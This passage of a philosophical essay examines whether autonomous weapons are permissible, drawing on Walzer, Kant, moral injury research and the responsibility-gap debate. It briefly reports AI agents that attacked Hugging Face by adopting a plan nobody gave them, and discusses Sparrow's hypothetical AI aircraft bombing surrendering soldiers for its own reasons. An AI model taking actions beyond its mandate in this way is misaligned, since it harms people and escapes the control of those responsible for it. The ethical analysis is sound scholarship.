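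Walzer admits that the snub was hard on men who had done what their leaders asked, but he still thinks it did a little to reaffirm the rules that the bombing had broken. He would have preferred Churchill to praise the crews' courage and tell the country that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

Lee argues in *Return from the Wilderness* that Harris has borne far more than his share of the blame. The directive that made German civilian morale the main target dates from 14 February 1942, nine days before Harris took command.

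Harris defended the bombing for the rest of his life, so any acknowledgement of wrong came from other people. A supporter of autonomous weapons could take some comfort from this, because a government might likewise acknowledge a wrong its machines had carried out. But blaming Harris also helped Churchill. A machine would be an even more convenient scapegoat, since it would not resent the blame or defend itself publicly.

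### From guilt to a rule about machines

A critic of autonomous weapons can turn Walzer's idea into an argument:

1. Some decisions to kill make the person who takes them guilty, even when they are right.
2. Only a being that can bear this guilt may take such decisions.
3. Machines cannot bear guilt.
4. Therefore machines may not take such decisions.

Walzer comes close to the second premise in another example, though it is about politics rather than weapons. A candidate can win an important election only by making a corrupt deal over school building contracts. Walzer says the candidate's supporters want him to make the deal "precisely because he has scruples about it", and would not want just anyone to make it. They can expect a man with scruples to break the rules only when he has to.

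The argument covers far fewer killings than the critic needs. Walzer contrasts his politician with Augustine's melancholy soldier, who is sad to kill in a just war but does no wrong. Since Walzer thinks soldiers are entitled to kill enemy soldiers, an ordinary lawful attack makes nobody guilty. The argument would rule out letting a machine decide to bomb a city in a supreme emergency, but not letting one decide to attack a tank column. The firing squad example suggests that Walzer might even welcome a machine that spared soldiers the feeling of guilt over lawful attacks.

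*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* extends the idea to all killing in war. Filler, writing for military officers, holds that authorising violence always leaves a moral burden, even when it is justified, and that the commander must carry this "moral remainder". He fears that AI will become a "moral car wash", in which a target passes through several layers of software, each adding a confidence score, until the commander feels the system has approved the attack and he has merely confirmed it. Filler regards guilt and hesitation as signs that a leader takes his responsibility seriously, and thinks they keep violence from becoming routine.

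This wider view has an old precedent. Walzer quotes Basil, a fourth-century bishop, who distinguished killing in war from murder but suggested that soldiers with "unclean" hands should stay away from communion for three years. Walzer describes this as a kind of impurity, closely related to guilt but different from it.

Filler's version requires the commander, not the weapon, to feel the weight of the killing. He could do this while using autonomous weapons if he treated the deaths as his own doing. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also dirty a commander's hands. If he chooses a less discriminating human method because it feels morally safer, and more civilians die, he has put his peace of mind before their lives.

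### Kant on guilt and repentance

Kant would deny that an act can be right and still leave a person guilty. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he argues that a duty makes an act necessary, and that two opposed acts cannot both be necessary, so duties never conflict. Only the grounds of duty can conflict, meaning the considerations that would normally create a duty. Suppose a soldier has promised to escort a family to safety at dawn, but finds a wounded child who will die without immediate help. The promise and the child's need are both grounds, but only the stronger one gives him a duty. If that is the child's need, he does no wrong by arriving late. He may be sorry for the family and owe them an explanation, but he has nothing to repent.

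Kant would therefore reject Walzer's description of the politician. Torture seems a clear case of using someone merely as a means, so Kant would presumably forbid it whatever harm the bombs might do. The politician who ordered it would be guilty because he had done the wrong thing. Walzer's defenders think this view makes morality too tidy. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes Stephen de Wijze's complaint that other theories treat moral conflicts like mathematical puzzles with a perfect solution.

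Kant does take guilt seriously after real wrongdoing. He describes conscience as an inner court in which a person is both the accused and the judge. The person must imagine the judge as someone else, because otherwise the accuser would always lose. Kant adds that an acquittal brings relief but no reward. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he admits that repentance cannot undo an act, but he calls the pain legitimate because the act still belongs to the person who did it, however much time has passed.

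Kant also distinguishes repentance from penance. A person who repents remembers his wrong and resolves to do better, while a person who does penance punishes himself. Kant thinks this self-punishment makes people gloomy and secretly hostile to virtue, but Walzer is drawn to penance because it makes the wrong public and sets a limit to the guilt.

On Kant's view, an agent that always did its duty would have no guilt. A critic who relies on Kant can object that a machine could not repent if it did wrong, but cannot claim that every justified killing calls for remorse.

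### A soldier with nothing to repent

A soldier could serve for twenty years without doing anything wrong. He would attack only lawful targets, take risks to protect civilians and never make a careless mistake. He would never feel remorse, because he would have no reason to. He would still be a moral agent, so feeling remorse cannot be a condition of moral agency.

The critic can reply that the soldier would feel remorse if he did wrong, and that a machine would not. This makes the capacity for remorse the condition. But a court would still convict a soldier who shot prisoners and was incapable of remorse, and might give him a longer sentence for showing none. Kant thought every human being has a conscience and that people we call unscrupulous merely ignore theirs, which would answer this example. That is hard to believe of some psychopaths, and courts do not generally excuse them.

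Remorse might matter for some other reason even if moral agency does not require it. It could restrain people before they kill, show that they understand what they have done, or be something they owe to the dead.

Expecting to feel remorse gives a person a reason to hesitate, but it often fails to restrain them. In 1968 American soldiers murdered between 400 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Walzer notes that many were sick with guilt in the following days. Others refused to fire at the time, and only their reluctance could have saved anyone.

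Engineers can build restraint into a machine in other ways. Arkin has proposed giving a weapon a running score that he calls guilt. The score rises when an attack does more harm to civilians than the weapon had estimated, and above a certain level the weapon can no longer use some of its munitions. This would serve part of the purpose of remorse, but the score limits only later attacks, and a weapon that mistook civilians for combatants would never add their deaths to it.

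A machine's corrections are harder to interpret as a sign of understanding. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a surveyor because it mistakes her tripod for a mortar. Engineers retrain the software and install the new version on every copy, and no copy makes that mistake again. A remorseful soldier could not guarantee that he would never repeat his mistake, let alone that his comrades would never make it. But the engineers would have followed the same procedure if the weapon had missed a tank. In both cases they would be correcting a wrong output. They could set the software to treat a civilian's death as a thousand times worse than a missed tank, but this would still be a difference of degree. A soldier who feels remorse recognises that he has wronged someone, which is a different kind of failure from missing a tank.

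Human expressions of remorse are imperfect evidence of understanding, since people can fake them to get a lighter sentence. A moving apology from a weapon would be even weaker evidence, because its makers could have trained it to apologize.

The surveyor's family might say that fixing the software is not enough. They may want somebody to admit that killing her was wrong and to be sorry for it. If the machine has no feelings, it cannot give them this, but the commander who launched it and the government that bought it can. The commander's remorse will mean little, though, if he regards her death as a technical fault for which the manufacturer should apologise. This is a good reason to insist, as Filler does, that commanders treat such deaths as their own responsibility. It is a weaker reason to prefer soldiers to machines, since a family may also never receive an apology after a human pilot's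 mistake.

### Moral injury

Remorse can also greatly harm the person who feels it. Moral injury is lasting psychological damage from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but PTSD typically involves fear, flashbacks and a constant sense of danger, while moral injury involves guilt, shame and a loss of trust.

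If killing damages those who do it, sparing them is a reason to use machines. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites Paul Scharre's remark that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons "bore the burden of killing". But Scharre also has doubts, and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed that burden over. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar argue that preventing such injuries makes using these weapons an ethical imperative. Unlike Walzer's double intention, moral injury is a reason to relieve soldiers of the decision to fire, not just to keep them out of danger.

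Angelo (2026) writes in *Treating Moral Injury* that research has linked killing in war to higher risks of PTSD, substance abuse and suicide. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, 40 to 65 per cent of American soldiers and Marines who fought in Iraq reported killing an enemy, and about 15 per cent of the soldiers and 30 per cent of the Marines reported killing a non-combatant.

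Far fewer veterans have a moral injury severe enough for a clinician to treat. *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (Litz, Walker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,002 veterans, and nearly 6 per cent screened positive, according to DAV, an American veterans' charity. This figure includes veterans who never fought, and moral injury can come from betrayal by a superior as well as from killing. Treatment can also help. Angelo reports a trial in which veterans given therapy designed for people who had killed did better than those given a more general therapy.

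Killing from a distance can still burden the people who do it. For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015) interviewed more than a hundred American drone crew members who had killed remotely. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported a negative one. One man went home unable to talk to his wife, then began thinking about the child of the man he had killed. After two weeks he broke down and sought help, wanting to know "if God was OK with what i was doing". He believed that the dead man had been trying to kill Americans, so his distress seems closer to agent-regret than to remorse.

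Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees said they had held back from a strike because something felt wrong, and believed they had prevented civilian deaths. They may have been right, although Campo had only their accounts. If they were right, the involvement that makes crews suffer may also make them careful.

Filler therefore sees moral injury as both a harm to prevent and a sign that those who use violence still feel its seriousness. He worries that an army that kills without distress will kill too easily. Walzer's objection to the utilitarians applies here. A rifleman who has killed lawfully is innocent, and it seems wrong to let him suffer because his suffering might restrain his government. It is fairer to place the burden on the commanders and politicians who choose to use force, as Filler mainly does.

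### Injury to the people behind the machine

Alexander, an American naval officer, doubts that autonomous weapons would spare the people who work with them from remorse. He argues that operators may come to feel responsible for what their machines do, especially if a machine kills civilians unlawfully. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funerals for destroyed ones and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. This shows that soldiers can grieve for a robot, but not that they would feel guilty about its actions.

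Alexander's comparison with Williams's lorry driver is more persuasive. He quotes Sussman's view that other people should let the driver off, but that the driver should not be too quick to let himself off. Alexander then imagines the owner of a self-driving car riding in it when it kills a pedestrian. The owner did not steer, yet he will probably feel some responsibility because it was his car and his journey. An operator who launches a weapon that kills a family may feel something similar, and more strongly, because he launched it to kill.

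Alexander presents this as a theoretical argument. The best available evidence comes from drone crews, who still decide when to fire. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years, compared with a typical 10 to 18 per cent of deployed combat troops. The drone figure does not measure moral injury, and it may be misleading even for PTSD, because the usual definition requires exposure to a threat that drone operators rarely face, and some may hide their symptoms. The American defence act for 2026 orders a study of both PTSD and moral injury in drone operators, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

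Xue and colleagues also report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch. This partly supports the case for autonomous weapons, because an operator who no longer chose the targets would be more like someone who only watches. Autonomous weapons could also expose fewer people to moral injury. If ten soldiers in a company of a hundred would come home with a moral injury, and five operators with autonomous weapons could do the company's work, at most five people could be injured this way.

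Crews who only watch suffer from helplessness when they see people die and cannot intervene. Galliott favours autonomous weapons for the soldiers' sake, but accepts that losing control over an attack could itself cause moral injury. An army could give its operators a button to stop the weapon. They would feel less helpless, but they would also have to live with the times they did not press it.

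## Responsibility for deaths in war

Walzer thinks there can be no justice in war unless particular people are responsible for what happens in it. "If there are recognizable war crimes," he writes, "there must be recognizable criminals." If an autonomous weapon killed prisoners, it would do what counts as a crime when a soldier does it, but there might be no criminal. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, for cases where a machine does serious wrong and it would be unfair to blame anybody for it.

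"Responsible" has several meanings. If lightning damages a guided missile's electronics and the missile hits a clinic as a result, the lightning is causally responsible. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) gives the example of a typhoon, which is causally responsible for the trees it blows down. An engineer who ignored a test showing that the missile's electronics were vulnerable would be morally responsible and deserve blame. A court might also find the manufacturer legally responsible even if nobody there was careless, because some laws impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

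Someone can also have to answer for a death without being to blame for it. The officer who ordered the launch may have done nothing wrong, but he still has to find out what happened, explain it to the families and see that they receive compensation. Zárdai uses the term "role responsibility" for duties that come with a position. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* warns officers against a related mistake, confusing traceability with accountability. The missile's log might show exactly which circuit failed, but it can only identify causes, not who is accountable.

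### General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before the Americans landed there. American attacks soon cut him off from many of his units. Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, most of them in Manila, while Yamashita was in the mountains far to the north. Prosecutors did not charge him with ordering the murders or even with knowing about them. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, and the U.S. Army hanged him in February 1946. Frank Murphy, a Supreme Court justice who voted to overturn the verdict, objected that the Americans had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and then condemned him for losing it.

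Walzer holds that commanders must train their soldiers in the rules of war, give clear orders, inspect their units and punish offenders. If their troops still commit many murders, he presumes that the commander is responsible, because he could probably have prevented them. But a commander can rebut this presumption, and General Yamashita had a good case. Walzer thinks the commission that tried Yamashita in effect held him strictly liable. Strict liability might frighten other generals into doing everything possible to prevent murders, but that does not make it just to hang a man who could have done no more.

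The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions later defined this responsibility more carefully. It makes a superior responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to expect it, and did not take "all feasible measures" to prevent or punish it. A commander who could do nothing is therefore not guilty. An officer whose autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people may be in a position similar to Yamashita's, with the important difference that he chose to launch the weapon.

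### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument runs as follows:

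1. A war is just only if someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the programmer for its choices.
3. It is also unfair to blame the commander.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody could punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow gives Kantian and Walzerian reasons for the first step. The Kantian reason is respect for persons. He says that we treat an enemy like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. The Walzerian reason is that rules such as discrimination apply to people, so the rules have no force unless we can say who broke them. Sparrow adds that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes, which is a reason to accept the first step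 whatever one thinks of Kant or Walzer.

The first step allows for some deaths without a culprit. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and condemns a weapon only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. The step also doesn't require that a trial be possible. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar points out that a dying man may use force to defend other people, although nobody will be able to hold him accountable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* answers that the man would still deserve blame if he killed wrongly, and that finding somebody to hold accountable differs from finding somebody who deserves to be held accountable.

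Sparrow would blame programmers who were negligent. But if programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

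Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But he argues that this doesn't extend to a weapon that chooses, because the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it. His argument relies on the broadly Kantian idea that an autonomous agent's actions come from ends that are in some sense its own, so they are imputable only to the agent.

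The last part of that inference is hasty. A gangster who hires a killer is guilty of murder, even though the killer acted freely. Sparrow admits in a note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance if they created the circumstances in which it acts. A commander who sends an armed machine towards a column of men creates such circumstances.

Sparrow also says in a note that the aircraft's reasons might not exist inside it in the form he gives them. "Revenge" might be an observer's description of a calculation that weighs factors the machine was programmed to consider. But if engineers chose those factors, the machine's ends are hardly its own, and there is less reason to excuse the engineers. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to what Sparrow had in mind, because they adopted a plan that nobody had given them, though the company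 running them could still bear some responsibility.

### Why not blame the machine?

Sparrow can imagine fining a robot that earned wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. But he argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. His test is that if we punished a robot for dropping a bomb and then learned that another machine had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it compensation. Nobody would feel this about a machine whose only "suffering" was friction in its unoiled gears.

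The argument that a machine cannot be to blame because it cannot suffer punishment is only partly Kantian. Kant did describe punishment as inflicting pain on someone because he has committed a crime. But he defined a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and this definition does not mention suffering. He also thought that a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself is to blame but should not be punished. If blame does not require punishment, a machine's inability to suffer does not prove that it is blameless.

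Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how an agent can be independent without being responsible. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. This worry does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right man than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects sophisticated weapons to be like these children for the foreseeable future, acting too independently for their commanders to be responsible but lacking the capacities they would need to be responsible themselves.

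If engineers built a machine that could suffer and deserve blame, Sparrow thinks it would be a full moral person. The result is a paradox, because armies want robots so that their soldiers need not die, but "our machines would have become our soldiers", and we should care about their deaths as much as we do about human deaths. The idea that such a machine would have moral claims on us is Kantian. The machine would also fit Walzer's picture of soldiers much better than a present-day weapon does, because it could be a victim of the war it was fighting.

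### Responsibility for permitted risks

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons by reconsidering the comparison with child soldiers. They agree that responsibility gaps can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the killing, perhaps nobody was fully responsible for it. But nobody had armed those boys or sent them to kill. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children, armed them and led them in massacres, so he is plainly responsible for the deaths they caused.

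Autonomous weapons resemble Kony's soldiers in this respect, since somebody has to arm them and send them out. The reply therefore seriously weakens Sparrow's comparison, and it identifies someone who is to blame whenever a commander uses a weapon recklessly. It is less helpful when the commander has been careful, because Kony wanted the massacres, whereas a commander might test a weapon for years and still see it kill the wrong people.

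Simpson and Müller base their argument about careful commanders on how people assign blame when bridges collapse. Officials set a bridge's tolerance level, which is how much it must withstand. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood so rare that strengthening it would have been a waste of money, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

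An autonomous weapon could have a tolerance level too. Regulators would set it, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame. If everyone fulfilled them and the weapon still attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, as the approved standard allowed, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller concede that this is a gap in blame. They compare the army to a company that sells a malaria drug known to cause hallucinations in a few patients. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is worth having.

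But the patients take the drug for their own benefit, while an autonomous weapon protects one country's soldiers and endangers another country's civilians. To decide when this is fair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example by James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death and a government can reduce that risk in different ways.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
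|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve the risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Lenman objects to shifting the risk, even though it saves more lives than halving it, because it makes one million people five times as likely to die so that others will be safer. Protecting half the population completely is also unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would be like this policy, because the army's own soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than they would from human soldiers. They therefore require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the danger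 be as low as technology allows.

These conditions are a sensible minimum, but they would be hard to enforce. The government that approves the weapon answers to its own voters, not to the civilians who bear the risk. It is also hard to tell from a single death whether the weapon meets its standard, so a victim's family might wait years to learn whether anyone was to blame. If the standard allows an average of one wrongful death per hundred attacks, a weapon that met it exactly would still cause three or more in about 8 per cent of sets of a hundred attacks.

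The Gradient raises a different objection, using the example of an army that trains a battalion so well that it endangers civilians less than any earlier one, and as little as possible. If one of its soldiers then murders a prisoner, nobody would excuse the killing as within the permitted risk, because the soldier chose to do it. The same would be true of a machine that really chose, as Sparrow's aircraft does. Simpson and Müller's account therefore works for weapons that fail as bridges do, and they do not offer it for machines that set their own ends. Under their account, some people must explain and compensate for deaths within the permitted risk, but nobody is to blame for them. Sparrow would have to show why such a death is worse than one from a faulty shell, for which there may also be nobody to blame.

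### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmer nor the machine can bear the blame. They do not endorse using such weapons, but they think a president or general could close the responsibility gap by signing a "blank check", a public promise to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. The signatory would receive praise for the machines' successes as well as punishment for their crimes.

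Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander for choices he did not control. Champagne and Tonkens answer that it is fair if he freely accepted the blame beforehand, knowing the risk. A ship's captain already accepts blame for what junior officers do, even when he did nothing to cause it. They admit that imposing blame on someone who did not cause the harm resembles scapegoating, but believe that informed consent removes the unfairness. They also expect that accepting blame in advance will make leaders cautious, and argue that the army should not use the weapons if nobody is willing to accept it.

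A promise can create a duty to answer. A general who signs one can owe the victims an explanation, and his government can owe them money. It is much harder to see how a promise could make him guilty. If a man offers to serve his brother's sentence for murder and a court accepts, the court punishes an innocent man. Kant argues in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that only the guilty person can bear guilt, unlike a financial debt, which anyone may pay on the debtor's behalf.

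The general may still be blameworthy if he signed without having the weapon properly tested, but he would be to blame for that recklessness even if he had signed nothing. If he took every reasonable precaution, the blank check only provides someone to blame, and he would be in Yamashita's position except that he volunteered for it.

### Punishing the robot

The Gradient's essay argues that a robot could itself be to blame, an option that Sparrow and most of his critics dismiss. A robot working among people would need to learn from their criticism, so its engineers would have to give it what the essay calls "machine guilt". A robot with machine guilt represents an act as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and revises its later choices accordingly, but it need not suffer. Two purposes of blame are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Blaming a robot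 with machine guilt could serve both, so the robot could deserve blame within the tasks it was trained for.

The essay concedes that harming someone may be part of what "punishment" means, so it uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishment* could deter other robots, teach the offender and show the enemy that the army takes the killings seriously. According to the essay, people who object only because they want the offender to feel pain should question that desire.

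This is the only reply to Sparrow that blames whatever chose to bomb the prisoners. If machine guilt were enough for moral agency, there would be someone to blame. But the essay also asks why engineers should not just tell the robot that it did wrong and have it correct itself at once, without punishment. It answers that this depends on how closely people want to copy their treatment of human offenders. Most people who believe in desert think that a murderer who has sincerely reformed still deserves his sentence. If nothing is lost by leaving out the robot's punishment, then that punishment looks more like a repair.

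People may be willing to blame robots anyway. In a 2012 experiment that The Gradient describes, participants played a game in which they had to find seven items. They always found more, but a robot called Robovie insisted that they had found only five and had lost. Many argued with it, and 65 per cent later said that it was at least partly accountable. No one said this of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming a machine for what people had made it do. An army that wanted to protect its officers could exploit this tendency by giving its weapons names and voices.

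### Sharing the blame

Some of Sparrow's critics think he looks for a single culprit when armies spread responsibility across many people. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, gives the example of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had overlooked his criminal convictions to let him enlist. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a medical form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis".

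Green was guilty of murder. Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame for leaving an obviously dangerous man on duty, and would have been to blame even if he had never killed anyone. A commander who uses a weapon with no moral understanding has a similar duty to know its limits. The American navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could not detect whether the country was at war, so its commanders were responsible for deciding where and when to lay it.

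This covers many of the cases that worry Sparrow, and it identifies people who are to blame for their own failures. It also covers crimes that commanders order themselves. In the Second World War General Curtis LeMay directed the fire-bombing of Japanese cities, and he would have been just as responsible if robots had flown the bombers.

But Green's superiors had warnings. A commander might use a weapon that has passed every reasonable test, and use it only where he should, and it might still bomb men who are surrendering. Under the Additional Protocol he is not guilty, because he had no information that should have led him to expect this. Sparrow objects that blaming commanders would be unfair, and Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness". That is hard to accept after the Yamashita case. A commander who did everything he should have done does not deserve punishment for bad luck,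 even if command may be a heavy burden.

Green's case still differs from the weapon's, because Green would have been a murderer even if Green's superiors had been faultless, whereas nobody is a murderer if the weapon's commander is faultless. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on whether the weapon is a tool or an agent. If it is only a tool, there is no murder, and the deaths are a terrible accident, like those from a faulty shell. If it is enough of an agent to commit murder, its lack of responsibility needs explaining. Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is enough of an agent to do wrong but not enough of one to be blamed. Child soldiers show that there can be such agents, but when they kill, the adults who armed them are usually to blame.

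Institutions can also take on responsibility. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* discusses AI systems that influence a government's decision to go to war. So many people contribute to such a decision that no individual seems responsible for the result, which is known as "the problem of many hands". The paper therefore proposes that another actor take responsibility for the machine's decisions, and considers oversight bodies for this role. Such a body could investigate, publish its findings and order compensation, which is much better than leaving families to search for the right official. But taking responsibility for a decision does not make the body guilty of it, just as a general does not become guilty by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does.

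*AI and the future of IR* argues that formal organisations can be moral agents, so an army or state may be blameworthy in its own right. An army that rushed a weapon into service would deserve blame even if no single officer had known enough to stop it. But an army that was as careful as its officers is no more to blame than they are.

### A machine that could bear the blame

Zárdai thinks there should be no weapons that decide on their own to kill, whether or not engineers can make them responsible. A machine that cannot bear responsibility lacks the capacities to understand a decision about life and death, so nobody should let it make one. If a machine could bear responsibility, it would have to be very like a human being, with values and plans it could reflect on and the knowledge that it had something to lose. Creating such a being only to send it to kill and be killed would be cruel.

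Zárdai's objection to making someone for the purpose of war goes further than Sparrow's paradox. Sparrow observes that responsible machines would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers, because their deaths would matter too. But armies already send human beings whose deaths matter, and neither Sparrow nor Walzer concludes that all war is wrong. Zárdai's objection doesn't apply to human soldiers, because none is created solely to fight, and even a conscript had a life before the army took him. The objection would be weaker if engineers built the machine for civilian life and it later chose to enlist, provided they had not designed it to want to.

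The charge of cruelty depends on the machine having an inner life. Zárdai assumes that anything with the other capacities for moral responsibility would also have phenomenal consciousness, because people use their feelings when they reflect and decide. The Gradient's essay assumes instead that engineers could build a blameworthy robot that felt no pain and had little or no moral status. If so, sending it to war would not be cruel. Semler's claim that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness would support the essay's assumption.

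Zárdai also weakens his own case against machines without responsibility. He says it would be unclear who was responsible for the people they killed, but he also says that the people who make and use animals and industrial robots are responsible for the harm they do, and that the same should be true of military machines. If their makers and users are responsible, there is no gap in responsibility. He would then have to rely on his other claim, that a machine should not decide what it cannot understand, which is an objection about judgement rather than responsibility.

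### Answering to other people

Elke Schwarz, who wrote with Renic about systematic killing, argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026) that years of writing about the responsibility gap have not closed it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Researchers and officials mostly ask how to make weapons comply with the law, or how to design "responsible AI", a label she considers so elastic that it may hollow out ethical thought. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people and regarding everyone affected by an attack as a human being, not a datapoint.

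Schwarz identifies something that strict liability and compensation funds leave out, although a word's origin cannot settle what people owe one another. Suppose a weapon kills a farmer's son, and the government pays the family within a week without admitting anything. The law may require no more, but the father could still reasonably want an officer to meet him, tell him why the army attacked that field and listen to his reply. Sparrow similarly claims that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

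A commander can answer for a death without being guilty of it or having chosen the target himself. He can explain why he sent the weapon to that area and what he knew about the mistakes it makes. But if no one can tell how the machine selects targets, he may not be able to say why it picked a particular man. An artillery officer often cannot say why a shell hit one man instead of another, but he can at least say that nothing selected the victim.

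Sparrow himself doubts that recent weapons choose very much. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he discussed a Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. The New York Times reported the attack as the work of a fully autonomous weapon. The drone flew to a filling station, recognised the propane tanks and tried to crash into them. Sparrow was not sure that it was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen gas tanks as the target and pointed the drone towards a particular station. He also finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, although in a sense it chooses its target.

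There is no responsibility gap in the filling station case. Whoever sent a drone to blow up propane tanks where civilians buy fuel has to answer for the deaths, and is to blame if he ignored the danger to civilians or had no lawful target. This is consistent with Sparrow's 2007 view that commanders were responsible for the weapons of the time. He still wants a ban, because he expects armies to hand over more and more decisions about targets unless people act together to stop them. He thinks people more easily see that something is wrong when they imagine a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing whom to attack.

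## Respect for the person killed

Suppose an army uses autonomous weapons that attack only lawful targets, and somebody answers for every death they cause. Many critics would still say that the weapons wrong the soldiers they kill, because no one who could see those soldiers as persons chose to kill them. This is the best defence of premise 1, that only a moral agent may decide to kill in war, because it gives the target a claim to have a moral agent decide whether to kill him. Sparrow's demand that somebody accept responsibility for the enemy dead already relied on respect for them, but respect may require more than someone taking responsibility afterwards.

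### Kant's formula of humanity

In the *Groundwork*, one version of Kant's categorical imperative requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends for oneself and use reason to pursue them. He says that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas a person has dignity, a worth that nothing else can match.

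People use one another as means all the time. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker agrees to the sale. Someone who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to a deception he does not know about. Force can also rule out agreement, as when a soldier makes a prisoner walk ahead of him through a minefield.

An enemy soldier does not agree to be shot either, so it is unclear how any killing in war could satisfy the formula. Part of the answer is that a soldier who shoots an attacker does not use him, because the soldier would be just as well off if the attacker had stayed at home. A sniper who wounds a man in order to shoot the comrades who come to help does use him, because the plan depends on the man lying there in pain.

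The other part comes from Kant's theory of law in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which permits force against someone who is wrongfully restricting another person's freedom. An attacker can accept this principle because it protects him too, even if he wishes it did not apply to him today. The principle also requires the defender to stop once the attacker drops his rifle. It justifies force by defenders more easily than force by invaders, so a Kantian who accepts the moral equality of soldiers needs a further argument.

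An attacker who stops advancing soldiers with an autonomous weapon does not use them as a means any more than a rifleman does. Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons would "instrumentalize and dehumanize their targets", but for an ordinary attack only the charge of dehumanizing is plausible. The critic therefore has to show that the attacker fails to treat the soldiers as ends in some other way.

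Kant supported the death penalty, but he condemned punishments that dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man or having dogs tear him apart. So even someone the state may kill keeps a claim to respect, and some ways of killing him violate it.

### Mousetraps and algorithms

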